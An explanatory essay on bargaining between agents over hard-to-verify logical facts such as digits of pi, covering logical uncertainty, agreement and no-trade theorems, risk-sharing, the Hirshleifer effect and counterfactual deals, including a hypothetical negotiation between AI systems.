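# Bargaining between AI agents over hard-to-verify logical facts, such as the digits of pi

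## What does it mean to be unsure of a digit of pi?

Bargaining over logical facts means making an agreement depend on a mathematical statement that neither party has worked out. A logical fact is a statement that mathematics alone makes true or false, so no future event can change it. The usual example is whether a remote digit of pi is odd or even. Two agents, which may be people, firms or computer programs, might agree that one pays the other if the digit is odd and collects if it is even. An agent that has not done the calculation may know as little about the answer as about a coin under a cup, and two such agents can sometimes make a deal that suits them both. The study of these deals draws on decision theory, the economics of information, bargaining theory and the theory of computation. It assumes that an agent can reasonably be unsure of something that calculation alone would settle,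 which standard probability theory does not allow.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer to illustrate the difference between being unsure of a coin toss and being unsure of a digit of pi. Someone who knows exactly what program the computer runs may still not know its output. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see, or the program may print the parity of the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi, which they have not had time to work out. Somebody has to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but thought alone is enough to work out the digit. Logical uncertainty is this second kind of ignorance, in which someone does not know a logical fact because they have not done the computation that would reveal it.

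An agent's credence in a statement is the probability the agent gives it. For the 10^100th digit of pi, Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, expects most people to give each of the ten possible values a credence of about one in ten, which makes one half for "odd". They do so even though nothing about the digit is random and nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly spread in the long run. The one half describes the agent's ignorance, not the digit. The computer engineer Wei Dai had asked on a mailing list what could justify a uniform distribution over a digit with a definite value, and another contributor, Hal (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, compared the digit to a coin that has already landed. One can look at the coin, or recite pi in one's head as far as the 21st digit, but until then the uniform distribution is the best available.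 Hal also noted a limit to the comparison. Looking at the coin is a different activity from reasoning about heads and tails, whereas finding a digit and reasoning about an unknown digit are both calculation, and the reasoning may take more work than finding the digit. With that reservation, an agent can use a statement such as "the millionth digit of pi is odd" as a logical coin, which is a logical fact used in place of a coin toss.

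### Savage's difficulty

In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem against his own theory of personal probability, one of the foundations of modern decision theory. To comply fully with the theory, someone "required to risk money on a remote digit of π" must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox.

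The trouble comes from coherence, the condition that probability theory places on a set of credences. Yuan's version has three parts: a trivially true statement gets credence 1, logically equivalent statements get the same credence, and the credence in A equals the credence in "A and B" plus the credence in "A and not B". Any statement that follows from the axioms of arithmetic is, given those axioms, equivalent to a trivial truth, so it must also have credence 1, however long its proof. A known procedure computes the digits of pi, so either "this digit is odd" or "this digit is even" has a proof, and a coherent agent is certain of whichever one does. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the 87,653rd digit is a 7, a perfectly coherent agent must be at least as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

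We cannot just assign a credence of one half to each parity of the digit and leave the rest of the theory unchanged. The entry on logical uncertainty at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, explains why. One of the two parities is false, and in classical logic a false mathematical statement implies everything, including that the agent will win a billion dollars. Since the agent gives that false statement a credence of one half, it would have to value a bet on the digit at half a billion dollars.

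The usual defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument, which holds that an agent with incoherent credences will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Applied to logical facts, the argument demands too much. A bookmaker who knows the digit can make a sure profit from anyone who does not, so an agent would have to know all of mathematics to be safe from every possible bookmaker. Whether an agent loses bets to someone who has done a long calculation seems a poor test of how well it reasons without having done that calculation.

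The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the problem in 1967, the same year Savage raised it. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 1967, reprinted 1988) separates Savage's case, in which an algorithm exists but is impractical to run, from cases in which nobody knows an algorithm or the person deciding has no access to one. Standard theory requires a person to be at least as confident of B as of A whenever A implies B. Hacking's repair, as Garrabrant and colleagues describe it, suspends that requirement until the person has proved the implication. The repair permits a credence of one half that the digit is odd, but unfortunately it also permits a credence of 0.97, because it doesn't specify what to believe before the proof.

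Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane of Carnegie Mellon University prefer to keep the strict standard and measure how far a person falls short of it. In their 2019 talk, *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, they answered Savage with a measure they had proposed in 1999, the rate of incoherence, which is roughly the sure loss an opponent can inflict relative to the size of the stakes. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the digit is odd, and the digit is odd. An opponent who knows this can win 50 cents from an agent who prices the ticket at 50 cents, but only 10 cents from one who prices it at 90. Calculation that moves a credence towards the truth therefore lowers the rate, which gives a meaning to Savage's idea that one can learn by thinking. But for a single digit, the rate depends on the true answer, which the bettor doesn't know.

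### Credences for a limited reasoner

Logical induction keeps the bookmaker but limits what the bookmaker can compute. Garrabrant and colleagues attach to every statement a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and they treat the price at which an agent will buy or sell the share as its credence. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven statements, while traders, which are procedures that run in polynomial time, read each day's prices and place orders. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) says that a trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no such trader exploits. Suppose the price of "odd" stayed at 60 cents for one remote digit after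 another. A trader who sold a share in each would collect 60 cents per share and pay out a dollar about half the time, making an average profit of 10 cents per digit indefinitely. The price therefore has to settle near 50 cents, unless some fast method predicts the digits, in which case a trader could use that method and the price would have to follow it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists, using an algorithm that pools the traders into one and looks each day for prices at which the pooled trader places no orders. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since its guarantees hold only in the long run and it does not choose which statements to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also lacks usable estimates of how much computation a reasoner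 needs for a given task, which matters for Savage's question about the effort that thinking takes.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, work with choices instead of credences. Suppose an agent can take either the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0, or a sure 0.6. The only advice Bayesian decision theory offers is to compute the digit and then choose, but the common-sense choice is the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces a long series of such choices and, each time, picks an option and estimates its reward. They require, first, that in the long run the estimates not exceed the agent's rewards on average. Second, if some efficiently computable rule of thumb keeps forecasting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have followed that rule often enough to establish that its rewards fall short of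 its forecasts by a total that grows without limit. Now suppose that at step t the agent chooses between the 2^t-th binary digit and a sure amount x. The rule "take x and expect x" never falls short, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. If the agent can't predict the digits, the rule "take the digit and expect slightly under one half" earns more than its forecast on average, so the estimate must also approach at least one half. Because its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, the agent has to earn the larger of the two amounts on average, which it can do only by taking the digit when x is below one half and the sure amount when x is above it, almost every time. It therefore behaves like someone with a credence of one half, though it need never write down a probability. Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by auctioning each decision among the rules. Bids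 are capped by past success, and the highest bidder determines the choice, pays its forecast and collects the reward. The agent needs somewhat more computing time than the rules it considers.

Both theories concern long runs, but two agents may be bargaining over a single digit. The agent described by Oesterheld and colleagues must converge to even odds on remote binary digits but may start with any odds, and they hold that no theory could give the right odds for a single bet with a colleague on, say, Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). For one digit, a credence of one half is a judgement based on the digits computed so far, which look evenly spread, and on the lack of any known shortcut. Whether a shortcut exists is an open question, and Oesterheld and colleagues know of no result on whether one can guess the nth digit better than chance without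 taking a number of steps at least proportional to n. The judgement seems safe for most purposes, and it is enough to put a value on a deal.

### Dividing what a deal is worth

The expected value of a deal to an agent is the sum of the deal's possible payoffs, each multiplied by the agent's credence that it will occur. Suppose Ana and Ben can run a joint project that yields 14 units if a certain digit of pi is odd and 10 if it is even. If they both have a credence of one half in each, the project's expected value is 7 + 5 = 12. If they fail to agree, Ana gets 2 units and Ben gets 4. These two amounts are the disagreement point. The gain from trade is how much more the two expect to get in total with a deal than without one, here 12 − 6 = 6.

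Ana and Ben would both prefer any division that gives her more than 2 and him more than 4 to having no deal, so self-interest alone doesn't determine which one they should choose. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximizes the product of their gains, a rule now known as the Nash bargaining solution. If Ana expects 4 and Ben 8, their gains are 2 and 4, and the product is 8. If Ana expects 5 and Ben 7, each gains 3 and the product is 9, the highest possible when the gains total 6. They could carry this out by giving Ana 6 and Ben 8 if the digit is odd, and Ana 4 and Ben 6 if it is even.

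Multiplying the gains, unlike adding them, selects the same division whatever scale each agent uses for its payoffs. This is useful because nobody knows how to compare a unit of satisfaction for Ana with a unit for Ben. If Ana doubles all her payoff numbers, every product doubles and the same division still has the largest product, whereas a rule that maximised the sum would start to favour her. The gains are equal in this example because each agent values every unit the same. When one of them values the first few units more than later ones, the rule can divide the units unevenly.

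### Straight bets and counterfactual deals

Two deals on the same digit, at the same credences, can differ in which resources back the promises. In a straight bet, the loser hands over resources that exist in the shared world. If Ana and Ben each own 10 units and bet them all on the parity of a digit, one will end up with 20 and the other with nothing, but both stakes existed from the start.

Suppose instead that Ben will own 100 units if the digit is even and nothing if it is odd, because a rule outside their control assigns the property by parity. Ana owns 10 units either way. They agree that Ana will pay Ben 10 if the digit is odd and that Ben will pay Ana 30 if it is even. At a credence of one half, the agreement is worth 15 − 5 = 10 units to Ana. Ben may like it too, since 10 units when he has nothing can matter more to him than 30 out of 100. Then somebody computes the digit, and it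 is odd. Ana owes 10 units in return for a share of property that Ben does not have and, given the arithmetic, never could have had. This is a counterfactual deal, in which one side pays only in a situation that the fact, once known, may rule out.

If the digit were a real coin, Ana could tell herself that it might have landed the other way. The Alignment Forum's entry notes that people easily imagine tails after seeing heads, even though the air currents and muscle movements of that toss ruled tails out, but find it much harder to imagine a world in which a mathematical fact is different. Harder need not mean impossible, since mathematicians asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false give sensible answers, such as that there would be elliptic curves of a kind that the theorem's proof excludes, rather than saying that everything would follow. Garrabrant and colleagues, who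 use this example, count good answers to such questions among the marks of a good reasoner, but they consider it unclear how well their own algorithm answers them. Before the digit is computed, none of this affects Ana's calculation, in which she treats 30 units from Ben like any other payment with a credence of one half. It matters once she knows that the digit is odd and has to decide whether to hand over her 10 units, which is the problem that Wei Dai later posed.

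## What can two agents gain from a deal that turns on an unknown digit?

Ana and Ben will make a deal like this only if both think it worth making while the digit is unknown. We assume for now that neither can compute the digit. They might want a deal because they disagree about how likely the digit is to be odd, because their property depends on the digit and they want to share the risk, or because they both want something they cannot divide and need a fair way to decide who gets it.

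### Betting on a difference of opinion

Suppose Ana's credence that the digit is odd is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4. They bet 10 units at even money, so Ben pays Ana 10 if the digit is odd and Ana pays Ben 10 if it is even. Ana expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units. Ben's credence that the digit is even is 0.6, so he also expects to gain 2. But the bet only transfers 10 units between them, so their combined gain is zero whatever the digit is. They expect a total gain of 4 units only because their credences differ.

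An outsider could profit from that conflict without knowing anything about pi. If a ticket pays 10 units when the digit is odd, Ben values it at 4 and will sell it for 4.50, while Ana values it at 6 and will buy it for 5.50. An outsider who buys from Ben and sells to Ana keeps 1 unit whatever the digit is. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) extends the Dutch book argument to groups in this way. A group can avoid a sure loss only if its members all offer the same odds.

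In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that the two credences could not differ if two conditions held. The agents must have a common prior, meaning that they would have the same credences if they had the same information. Their credences must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Cowen and Hanson give the argument in plain language. There may be many situations in which it is common knowledge that Ana's credence is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4. Ana may have different reasons in different situations, but her credence is always 0.6. If she knew only that she was in one of these situations, her credence would be an average of 0.6s, which is 0.6. By the same reasoning, if Ben knew only that, his would be 0.4. But they would then have the same information, so with a common prior their credences would have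 to be equal, which is a contradiction.

*Information, trade and common knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves a related result. Suppose that traders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, that they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be under each outcome, and that their holdings are Pareto optimal, meaning that no exchange could make one trader better off without making another worse off. They then receive private information. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone accepts it, then everyone must be indifferent between trading and not trading, and strictly risk-averse traders will not trade at all. Otherwise, they could have improved on their original holdings by planning in advance to trade in exactly those situations, so those holdings would not have been Pareto optimal.

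Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a one-dollar bet. In their example, a clue numbered 1 to 5 bears on an event with two outcomes, here called odd and even. Both bettors know how likely each combination is:

| Clue | Odd | Even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ana learns only which of the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains the clue, and Ben learns only which of {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} contains it. Ana wins the dollar if the outcome is odd. Suppose the clue is 3. Ana knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes an odd outcome twice as likely as an even one. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes an even outcome twice as likely as an odd one. If each considers only their own information, both accept the bet.

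If each also considers what the other's acceptance reveals, neither has a reason to bet. Ben would recognise clue 1 and refuse, because it strongly favours odd. So if Ana saw "1 or 2" and Ben accepted, she could infer that the clue was 2, which favours even, and she would refuse. Similarly, Ana would recognise clue 5 and refuse, so if Ben saw "4 or 5" and Ana accepted, he could infer that the clue was 4, which favours odd, and he would refuse. Ana, who actually saw "3 or 4", can therefore infer that Ben will accept only if the clue is 3. In that case odd and even are equally likely and the bet is worth nothing to her, so she will decline if she dislikes risk even slightly.

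*Information-based trade* (Bond and Eraslan, 2006) describes one exception to the no-trade result, in which trading on information produces a real gain. An asset, such as a controlling stake in a company, is worth 2 in one state of the world and 1 in another if its owner takes the right action for that state, and nothing otherwise. The states are equally likely, and the buyer and seller each have a private signal that is right three times in four. The buyer offers 0.8. A seller whose signal points to the less valuable state expects 0.75 from keeping the asset, so she sells. If her signal points to the better state, she expects 1.5 and keeps it. The buyer therefore learns the seller's signal when she accepts, and with both signals he can expect to make at least 0.9 from the asset. Ana and Ben cannot gain in this way if all they know about the digit is that the digits of pi look evenly spread,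 because neither has any evidence to pass on.

### Do the theorems cover agents with limited computing power?

The standard proofs assume coherent agents, who would agree about a digit of pi only because they already knew it. The theorems would be useful here only if they covered agents who don't know the digit.

Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked whether real agents could carry out the conversation that Aumann's theorem seems to require. Two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates and revising them. Aaronson proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates will be within ε of each other after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. On the order of 2,000 messages are therefore enough to bring the estimates within 0.1 of each other with 95% probability, however much the agents know. Aaronson also constructed a version for agents with limited computing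 power, who add random noise to their messages and estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. The time this takes doesn't depend on how much they know either, but even when ε and δ are both one half, the bound is more than 2^36,864 calls to the agents' basic routines. Aaronson expected that others could improve on this.

The construction assumes that both agents can evaluate the quantity in any state of the world. They could read next year's rainfall off a complete description of the state, but evaluating the parity of a digit means computing the digit, which Ana and Ben cannot do. Aaronson allows approximate evaluation, but this doesn't help, because an approximation close enough to distinguish 0 from 1 would reveal the parity. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes his result as reducing the problem of taking part in the conversation to the problem of computing correct credences,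 which Ana and Ben cannot solve. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as open questions when two agents can agree efficiently and when the estimate they agree on is close to the truth.

One way around the difficulty is to allow "impossible possible states". Ana and Ben treat two worlds as possible, one where the digit is odd and one where it is even, although one of them contradicts arithmetic. Cowen and Hanson use this device to extend the agreement results to agents who don't know all logical truths. The parity is now easy to read off in each imagined world, and Aumann's argument works as before. But the argument needs a common prior over these worlds, and the two agents must agree on what, say, an inconclusive calculation indicates about the digit, which the axioms of arithmetic don't determine.

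Hanson's doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, considers agents he calls "Bayesian wannabes". They have a common prior and want to reason perfectly, but they make errors because they cannot do all the calculations. If two such agents, Ana and Ben, knowingly disagree about something, and Ana believes that her own estimates are right on average, she must conclude that Ben's are wrong on average. Ben's average error is the same number in every possible state of the world, so no private information about the world can help either of them work it out. Hanson shows that, under fairly weak conditions on the agents' self-awareness, any lasting disagreement between them implies a disagreement of this purely computational kind. *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) is the published version of the argument.

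Hanson illustrates a computational disagreement with two agents valuing a gold coin. They agree on its height, its radius and the price of gold, but they use different approximations of pi, so they calculate different volumes and values. Each may know exactly which method the other uses and still keep their own, perhaps because it suits their hardware. Hanson thought this was possible but was not sure it was rational. A disagreement about a digit of pi is of the same kind, because the digit doesn't depend on any facts about the outside world. A theorem about differences in information therefore doesn't rule out Ana and Ben's bet.

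There is still a good argument against the bet. Cowen and Hanson point out that an agent's opinion depends partly on its style of analysis and chosen assumptions, and that an agent who doesn't know which approach is most reliable should average over several. If neither Ana nor Ben has reason to think their own approach is better, both should average their estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.5, which leaves them no reason to bet. They might still disagree if each started from a prior that favoured their own judgement. Aaronson found that limits on communication and computing explain less of people's disagreement than he had expected, and concluded that the assumption of a common prior was "fundamentally misguided". He may be right about religion or politics, but it is hard to see why two agents would have different priors about the parity of a remote digit when neither knows a shortcut for predicting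 it. A difference of opinion is therefore a poor reason to trade on a digit of pi, though it may be a better reason to trade on an unproved conjecture, about which mathematicians can have different hunches.

### Sharing a risk

The no-trade theorem assumes that the traders have already met any need for insurance. As Bond and Eraslan note, it doesn't rule out trade to share risk, which can benefit both sides even when their credences are the same.

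Suppose a warehouse contains 100 units of some good, and a rule assigns all of them to Ana if the digit is odd and all of them to Ben if it is even. Both agents think odd and even are equally likely. For each agent, the utility of x units, meaning how much the agent values having them, is √x, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Ana's expected utility is ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. Since √25 is also 5, she would trade her claim for 25 guaranteed units, and so would Ben.

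Now suppose they agree to pool their claims and take 50 units each, whatever the digit is. Each then has a utility of about 7.07, having exchanged a position worth 25 certain units for 50 certain units. The warehouse contains no more than before, so the gain comes from removing a risk that neither wanted to bear. They can get this gain only if they agree before either learns the digit. After pooling, their holdings are Pareto optimal and the no-trade theorem applies, so private clues about the digit would give them no reason to trade again.

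Both agents can gain even if only Ana dislikes risk. If Ben values every unit equally and has other property to pay with, Ana's uncertain claim is worth 50 units to him but still only 25 to her, so they both gain if he buys it at any price in between. The Nash bargaining solution puts the price at just under 37 units, slightly below the midpoint of 37.5. Ana's caution gets her slightly worse terms because each extra unit Ben pays lowers his utility by the same amount but raises hers by less and less.

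If their credences differ, one deal can combine risk-sharing with betting. Suppose again that both have square-root utility, but that Ana's credence in "odd" is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4. Instead of always dividing the warehouse equally, they could give Ana about 69 units and Ben 31 if the digit is odd, and the reverse if it is even. Ana thinks "odd" is more likely, but she would have so much less if the digit were even that a promise of an extra unit in that case is worth as much to her as a promise of one if the digit is odd. The same is true of Ben, with odd and even swapped. Although they still disagree about the digit, both would now accept only even odds on any small further bet, so the outsider who was selling tickets would find no difference in their prices to exploit.

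Few people own assets whose value depends on a digit of pi, but an asset's value can depend on other logical facts. One company may sell encryption that is secure only if no fast method exists for factoring large numbers, while a competitor sells a replacement that customers will need only if such a method exists. The two companies could insure each other against the answer to this mathematical question, as Ana and Ben do.

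### A digit as a lottery

A digit can also be useful when nothing the two agents own depends on it. Suppose Ana and Ben have inherited a painting that they can't divide. Each values it at 100, and neither gets it unless they agree. Under Nash's rule, the best agreement is the one that maximises the product of their gains. If Ana gets the painting, she gains 100 and Ben gains 0, so the product is 0. If Ana gets it when an unknown digit is odd and Ben gets it when the digit is even, each expects to gain 50 and the product is 2,500. The lottery is therefore the better agreement, unless one of them can afford to keep the painting and compensate the other.

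The agents can use a digit for a lottery without meeting or trusting a referee, because anyone who calculates it correctly, however much later, will get the same answer. If they tossed a coin instead, they would both have to see the toss or trust whoever reported it, and they could not repeat it to check. But nobody can know the result of a coin toss in advance, whereas the digit is fixed before the lottery begins, so whoever proposes it may have picked one that they already know.

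Cryptographic coin flipping is meant for people who can't meet and don't trust each other. In 1981, the computer scientist Manuel Blum described a way to toss a coin by telephone. In a simple version, Ana secretly chooses 0 or 1 and sends Ben a coded number that commits her to her choice without revealing it. Ben then announces a 0 or 1 of his own. Ana reveals her choice, Ben checks it against the coded number, and Ana wins if the two choices match. In some versions, the coded number completely determines Ana's choice, so Ben lacks only the computing power to find it. His uncertainty is then logical uncertainty, as it is with a digit of pi. Unlike a digit of pi, though, the result depends on both their choices, so neither can choose it alone. Ana learns the result first and might refuse to reveal a losing choice, so they should agree beforehand that refusing counts as losing.

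### When to split instead

If the agents can divide what they both want, a lottery is often the wrong choice. Suppose they can either take 50 units each or let a digit decide, with even odds, who gets all 100. If utility is linear, so that every unit is worth the same, both agents are indifferent. If utility is concave, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, both prefer to split. With square-root utility, splitting gives each agent a utility of 7.07, while the lottery gives an expected utility of only 5. They would choose the lottery only if 100 units were worth more than twice as much to them as 50. For example, if each wants to build something that needs at least 80 units, then 50 units are useless to both, and the good is in effect indivisible.

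Splitting has a greater advantage over gambling if nobody will ever compute the digit. Suppose Ana and Ben, AI systems built by competing developers, are negotiating over a distant part of the universe worth 100 units. Ben asks for a share and claims in return that if a certain digit of pi is even, a parallel universe exists in which Ana will receive a similar share. If the digit is odd, there is no such universe and his offer is worthless. They could leave the territory untouched until someone computes the digit, and then give it to Ana if the digit is odd and to Ben if it is even. But neither system can compute the digit if it is in position 10^(10^10), a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Both therefore give "even" a credence of about one half and agree to split the territory evenly, in exchange for a similar split of the parallel universe if there is one.

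An even split is clearly better than waiting, because the territory would stay closed for ever if they waited. Even an agent with linear utility, who would otherwise be indifferent between splitting and gambling, prefers 50 units to a lottery that is never settled. Whether Ana should give up half of the territory depends on the disagreement point, which is what each agent would get without a deal, and not just on the digit being equally likely to be odd or even. If she would control all 100 units without a deal, an even split means giving up 50 units here for an even chance of 50 elsewhere, which is worth 25 at most if her utility is linear. She should refuse unless Ben's share of the parallel offer is at least twice as large. If they would otherwise fight over the territory, each with an even chance of winning it, Ana could expect only 50 units without a deal, so she would lose nothing by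 splitting even if the parallel universe did not exist.

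## Why does a known digit leave nothing to bargain over?

Ana and Ben had good reason to pool their claims on the warehouse. But suppose somebody publishes the digit before they sign. The digit is odd, so all 100 units belong to Ana. The day before, she would gladly have traded her claim for 50 guaranteed units. Now any transfer to Ben makes her worse off, and he has nothing to offer in return. If the digit had been even, Ben would have all 100 units and no reason to share them.

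The other reasons for a deal disappear too. Ana and Ben can't bet on a difference of opinion, because both are now certain that the digit is odd. They can't use the digit as a lottery for the painting either, since both know who would win.

The prospect of an early announcement makes them both worse off, even though the warehouse still contains 100 units. If they know that the digit will come out before they can sign, each has only the uncertain claim. With square-root utility, that claim is worth 25 certain units to each of them, while pooling would give each 50. Each would therefore give up to 25 of those 50 units to delay the announcement until after they sign.

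### The Hirshleifer effect

*Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets* (Gottardi and Rahi, 2012) states the general result that if everyone learns the true state of the world before markets open, no trade that shares risk can benefit both sides. Economists call this loss of risk-sharing the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, whose 1971 paper *The Private and Social Value of Information* analysed how public information can be worthless or even harmful to the people who receive it. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Jacques Drèze with noticing the effect first.

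Hatchondo illustrates the effect with an economy of two agents, one good and two possible states, whose probabilities everyone knows. The warehouse is such an economy. Before anyone knows the digit, "a unit if odd" and "a unit if even" are in effect two different goods. Ana has 100 of one and Ben has 100 of the other, and they can swap 50 for 50. Since they agree on the probabilities and the total is always 100, they can both gain from swaps until neither's share depends on the digit. Once they know that the digit is odd, a claim to a unit if it is even is worthless. Only one good is left, and Ana has all of it. They both want more of it, so no exchange can benefit them both.

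The harm depends on whether the news comes before or after the trade. If Ana and Ben pool their claims first and then learn that the digit is odd, Ana hands over 50 units as agreed, and the news doesn't change what either of them ends up with. Hirshleifer concluded that people who have already traded to their best positions have no reason to want such news or to fear it. If the news is due before they can trade, they would pay an outsider to withhold it.

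Public news can also be worthless but harmless. In Hirshleifer's main example, everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year everyone will have 200 units in the good state, which has a probability of 0.6, or 80 in the bad state. A claim to one unit in the good state sells for 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit in the bad state sells for 0.5, because corn will be scarcer then. If everyone learns that the good state is coming, the price of the first claim rises to 0.5 and the second becomes worthless. But nobody eats anything different, because they all own the same things and had no reason to trade. Their expected utility is the same whether or not they expect an announcement. Ana and Ben, by contrast, own opposite claims, so an announcement enriches one at the other's expense, and the prospect of it is an extra risk for both.

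This loss is easy to miss when looking only at totals. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, considers economies whose total demand is the same as if one imaginary person owned everything. Better information makes every real person in such an economy worse off, but the imaginary owner is indifferent to it, just as someone who owned the whole warehouse would be indifferent to the digit.

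### Foreknowledge and discovery

Hirshleifer separated two kinds of information. Foreknowledge is knowing early what nature will reveal to everyone anyway, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is recognising something that may already exist but that only human action can reveal. His examples of discovery include the properties of materials, the laws of physics and the millionth digit of pi. He used the digit to ask what knowing it is worth, whereas Savage had used a remote digit four years earlier to ask what a rational person must know.

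The difference affects when people can insure. Someone who wants insurance against tomorrow's rain knows they must buy it today. Ana and Ben have no such deadline for a digit of pi. They can negotiate until someone computes it, but anyone with a fast enough computer could do that at any moment. Something similar happened in financial markets in 2001, when the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates twice outside its published schedule. Hatchondo cites a study by Banerjee and Seccia, which found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings but none before the two surprise cuts. If part of the usual trading was insurance, the surprise cuts left people without it.

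With discovery, an answer may also never arrive. Hirshleifer imagines an alloy with a melting point so high that it would make nuclear fusion power cheap. Such an alloy is either possible or impossible, but if nobody makes it, investors cannot tell whether it is impossible or nobody has tried hard enough. Their decisions must therefore depend on the chance that somebody makes it in time. If the alloy has a 60% chance of being possible, and researchers have a 50% chance of finding it if it is, the chance of good news is only 30%. As Hirshleifer put it, "no news is bad news" for the alloy. A lack of news about a digit favours neither side, however, because a finished computation gives an answer whether the digit is odd or even. Ana and Ben still need to agree on what happens to the warehouse if nobody ever computes the digit.

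The economist Mandler argues that facts which somebody must act to uncover are at least as common in economics as facts that become known on their own, as the weather does. A person's genes, for example, are already fixed, as a digit is, but it takes a test to read them. Hatchondo reports a survey of people whose relatives had a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer. When offered a free test for the gene responsible, 57% declined, partly because they thought they might lose their health insurance. People may refuse a test for many other reasons, including dread, so the figure doesn't measure the Hirshleifer effect. But Ana and Ben have the same worry about insurance, which is that nobody will insure them against a result everyone already knows.

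People who have bet on a fact, unlike people who want to insure against it, may be too eager to uncover it. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race that costs $100 to run and is worth only $5 to society as a way of finding the fastest horse. An owner who is sure of his horse might expect to win $90 by betting on it, which won't cover the race, but several equally sure owners can share the cost. Similarly, when Ana's credence in "odd" was 0.6 and Ben's was 0.4, each expected to gain 2 units from their bet. If the computation costs 3 units, they can pay 1.5 each and still expect to gain 0.5 each, although together they are certain to lose 3.

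### A favour from a world that cannot exist

In these examples, both agents live in the same world and the digit determines who owns what. A digit might also determine whether the world in which one agent promises to pay exists. In November 2025, Wei Dai included the interaction between bargaining and logical uncertainty in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems he had tried to make clearer to other people. A comment on the list, *Logical uncertainty, computation costs and bargaining over potential nothingness*, tries to show how an agent could avoid the problem. Its example uses Agent-4, an AI system built by an American company, and Agent-4's rival at the Chinese company DeepCent, both from *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story.

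In the comment's first case, DeepCent's system asks Agent-4 for a concession and offers a return that depends on the millionth digit of pi. The comment gives no amounts, so suppose DeepCent's system wants 50 units of territory and promises Agent-4 150 units in a parallel universe that exists only if the digit is even. If Agent-4 thinks the digit is equally likely to be even or odd, the promise is worth 75 units to it on average, and accepting gains it 25 on average.

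But an ordinary computer can find the millionth digit of pi in seconds, and the digit is odd. Once Agent-4 computes the digit, its credence in "even" falls to zero, and so does the value of the promise. If it accepted now, it would lose 50 units and gain nothing. No universe has a different millionth digit of pi, so nobody anywhere could return the favour. Since the computation is so quick, Agent-4 should do it before answering.

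This defeats the demand only because the digit is easy to compute and turned out to be odd. If the digit had been even, the promise would still have stood, and Agent-4 would have had to ask how anyone in a parallel universe could keep it. A footnote in the comment expresses this doubt, calling it unclear how Agent-4 could influence the parallel universe at all. The main advice in the comment is to avoid counterfactual bargaining over conditions that are hard to verify.

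### Would a coin be any different?

Suppose a coin toss instead of a digit settles the counterfactual deal between Ana and Ben. On heads, Ben owns nothing and Ana pays him 10 units, while on tails he pays her 30. The coin lands heads. If this is the only toss and tails never happens anywhere, Ana is in much the same position as she would be with an odd digit.

But some physicists think tails may be just as real. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a toss that depends on a quantum event has both results, each in its own branch of the universe. In the tails branch, Ben owns 100 units and Ana's counterpart is waiting for her 30. Suppose Ana cares about her counterpart as much as about herself, and the Ben in that branch pays only if he correctly predicts that Ana will pay in this one. Ana's 10 units here then secure 30 units there. If the payments depend on a digit instead,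 the digit is odd in every branch, so her 10 units secure nothing.

Commenters discussed this difference in 2012 under Wei Dai's post *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, where he first set out his problem. One argued that an agent who observes a coin may learn only its own location, since the other outcome also exists and matters just as much. The commenter said that an agent who computes a digit instead learns which of two imagined worlds exists, and that the other has no value. Another commenter allowed that an agent might still care about worlds where mathematics works differently, but found it hard to say how anyone could calculate what happens in them.

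The argument for paying after a coin toss relies on controversial physics and on an unusual concern for other branches. The traders in Hirshleifer's paper care only about their own consumption, so they would keep their 10 units after a coin toss as readily as after a computation. Some people argue that Ana should pay even when a digit has ruled out Ben's side of the deal, because she would have agreed to it before she knew the digit, but that argument doesn't depend on the other world existing.

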